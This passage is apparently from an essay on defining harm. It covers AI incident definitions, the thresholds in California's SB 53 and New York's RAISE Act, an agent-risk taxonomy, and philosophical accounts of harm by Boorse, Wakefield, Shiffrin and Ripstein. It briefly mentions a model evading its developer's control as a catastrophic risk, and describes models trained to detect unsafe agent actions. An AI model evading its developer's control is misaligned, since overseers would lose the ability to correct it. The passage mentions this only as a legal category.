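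In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to any of several harms, including injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and "harm to property, communities or the environment". The locked room could count as a violation of human rights. But the last item uses the word "harm" again, so somebody still has to decide what harms a community.

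Recent laws on the most capable AI models add numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage. Either must arise from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a model helping someone create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

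A regulator can count deaths and add up repair bills without a utility function, but no fact about injuries makes 51 people the right threshold for California's law. Legislators had to judge how much damage justified special duties for developers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

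The thresholds can also conflict with most people's ranking of outcomes. Under California's definition, an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold, while one that kills 40 and injures nobody does not. This is tolerable because the law uses the number to decide which risks developers must manage, but a hospital or court that used it to decide which incident did more harm would get the wrong answer.

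Lists of the harms that AI agents can cause when they use software tools on a user's behalf have become more detailed. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Agent DoG* (2026) sorts risks by their source, how the agent fails and what damage results. It divides the damage into ten categories, including harm to privacy, finances, physical health and reputation. The laboratory trained models to detect whether any step in a full record of an agent's actions was unsafe. The models don't need a utility function for each user to do this.

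Some of the categories depend on judgements that a list might have avoided. Psychological harm includes negative effects on "emotional well-being", and harm to fairness includes "unjust" outcomes. The tenth category covers wasted resources and missed opportunities "not captured by other harm categories". An agent that overlooks a cheaper flight may therefore do harm, which brings back the omission problem, although the agent, unlike Batman with his golf clubs, has a job to do. The list needs such a category to cover injuries its writers had not thought of, but whoever applies it must then decide which unlisted losses matter.

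The categories do not help much when avoiding one harm causes another. Suppose an agent can stop a fraudulent payment of $500 only by sending a customer's medical records to the bank. Sending the records is a privacy harm, and letting the payment through is a financial one. To choose, the agent needs to know which is worse for the customer, and that may depend on what the records contain.

### Can biology choose the items?

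Harman is willing to describe bad states more generally, as those "worse in some way than the normal healthy state" of the person's species. If biology alone determined what is healthy, one could choose the items on a list without judging anyone's welfare. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defended a view of health that might make this possible in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). His definition works in three steps:

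1. Choose a reference class, consisting of an age group of one sex of a species.
2. Find what each organ or process typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. This is its normal function.
3. Count an internal state as a disease if it reduces a function below its typical efficiency.

For example, the heart contributes to survival by pumping blood. A woman of 30 has a disease if her heart pumps much less efficiently than is typical for women of her age, whether or not she minds. The range of efficiency is a biological fact, but Boorse accepted that the exact point at which efficiency becomes abnormal is partly a matter of convention.

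The psychologist Jerome Wakefield replied in *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992) that a disorder must be a *harmful* dysfunction. Some internal mechanism fails to do what evolution selected it to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Wakefield pointed out that people can live well with one working kidney. Surgeons who remove a kidney from a living donor do not think they have given the donor a disorder, although evolution equipped people with two.

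Boorse and Wakefield were defining disease and disorder, but similar examples show that dysfunction differs from harm. A vasectomy stops part of a man's reproductive system from working, which may be good for him if he wants no more children. A list of dysfunctions would also leave out some clear harms, such as torture by electric shocks that do no lasting damage, because the victim's nerves are working properly when they produce pain. Boorse could accept both points, because he claimed only that facts determine what is a disease, not that every disease is bad for the person who has it.

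*Harm and the boundaries of disease* criticises discussions of harm and disease for analysing disease carefully while relying on obvious examples of harm, such as death and dismemberment. It also questions the assumption that a harm-based account of disease must depend on values. But removing values from Wakefield's definition would require a value-free definition of harm, so his definition cannot supply one.

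A species norm also ignores differences between people. The deaf woman who later values her life almost as highly as before is still in a bad state by this standard, and so is a child who grows up happily in a deaf community. Harman can reply that a harm may be small and that causing it may be permissible. But facts about how human ears normally work are not enough to determine how small the harm is.

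### A condition against the person's will

Shiffrin defines harm by the person's will instead of a list of injuries. A harm is a condition so foreign to someone that it produces "a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and one's will" (quoted by Rabenberg). She counts pain, disability and death as harms because they impose experiences or limits that people do not choose. A surgeon's cut may therefore be an injury or ordinary treatment, depending on whether the patient refuses or consents.

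In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from an aeroplane as gifts to people on an island. One bar breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold, which is worth millions, and may be glad on balance that it fell. Shiffrin still thinks the donor harmed him and owes him an apology, because harming someone without consent is much harder to justify when the aim is to give him an extra benefit than when it is to save him from a greater harm. She applies the same reasoning to having children, since nobody consents to the burdens that come with life.

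Shiffrin's account does not require a comparison with another life, so it can apply to people who would not otherwise have existed. It also deals well with the dying patient who asks for deep sedation. Sedation is a severe loss on a measure of human power, but on her account the harm is the unrelieved pain, because that is what the patient is struggling against.

Rabenberg objects, among other things, that mice can suffer harm though they probably have no wills. Shiffrin replies that torn antennae and damaged plants involve harm only in an extended sense, and that she wants to isolate a central notion of harm for individuals. Rabenberg answers that death and injury are central examples of harm, whoever suffers them.

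He also describes a severely depressed man who currently wants nothing. Breaking the man's arm would plainly harm him, even though it would not clash with his will. A clash can also occur without harm. A mother who orders her daughter to stop playing in the mud may frustrate her thoroughly without harming her. A defender of the account could call this a small, justified harm that prevents a larger one, though Rabenberg thinks that description is forced.

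Applying Shiffrin's account requires knowing what a person wills and how strongly, since only a substantial clash between her will and her condition counts. The genius is a particularly difficult case if the brain injury also lowers her ambitions to match her new abilities, because her present condition then suits her present will. One could appeal to what she wanted before the injury or would want if she understood her loss, but desire theories of welfare face the same choices. The will can replace some other measures of welfare, such as pleasure, but on a desire theory it largely determines what welfare is.

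### Authority over body and property

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves no trace, and you never find out. Ripstein thinks the man has wronged you without harming you, and that the law may forbid what he did.

Ripstein therefore rejects Mill's harm principle as the test for which acts a state may prohibit. He argues instead that the state may protect each person's authority to decide how to use their own body and property. People can violate this authority by damaging someone else's body or property, or by using it without permission. Either act is a violation because it takes over choices that belonged to the other person, whatever its effect on that person's life.

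This gives clear answers in several cases that were difficult for the formal definitions. The lottery winner owned the whole prize, so the thief wronged her however rich she remains. Robin did not own Batman's golf clubs, so he has no complaint. A hospital may not take the organs of Billy, the healthy passer-by, and nobody has to compare his utility with that of the five patients. These answers depend on who owns what and who gave permission, not on how well anyone's life is going.

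Ripstein does not offer this as a definition of harm, and it would be a poor one, because earthquakes and diseases harm people without violating their authority. The table below compares his test with the others, treating each as if it were a complete account of harm.

| Case | In a bad state? | Loss of a basic good? | Condition against the will? | Violation of authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner loses half the prize | No | Unclear, since money may be only a means | Yes, if the clash is substantial | Yes |
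| Child is blind from conception | Yes | No, since he never had sight | Yes, if he minds enough | No |
| Stranger naps in an empty house | No | No | Not while the owner is unaware | Yes |
| Mouse breaks its leg in a fall | Yes | Yes | No, if mice have no will | No |

The blind child also shows why rights do not easily solve the non-identity problem. Harman discusses James Woodward's proposal that future people have a right against policies that will poison them, at least when a safe and reasonable alternative exists. Such a right may explain what is wrong with the lax policy on nuclear waste. But if a mother's temporary condition affects the genes of the egg her child develops from, she has not interfered with the body of anyone who already existed. Harman adds that Woodward doesn't explain why people have a right not to be poisoned by waste but no right against an amputation that would save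 their lives.

Authority also doesn't measure how much someone has lost. The man who naps in your bed and an arsonist who burns down your house both interfere with your property. Common-law courts usually award a token sum for a trespass that does no damage and far more for one that causes a real loss. Even when the right establishes who may sue, the court has to assess the loss to set the compensation.

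A similar question arises when respecting one person's authority would lead to another person's death. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to shelter in a stranger's empty cabin. Common-law courts generally treat this as a case of necessity, so he may stay until the storm passes but must pay for the window. Ownership explains why he must pay. A natural explanation for why he may enter is that freezing to death would be much worse for him than a broken window is for the owner.
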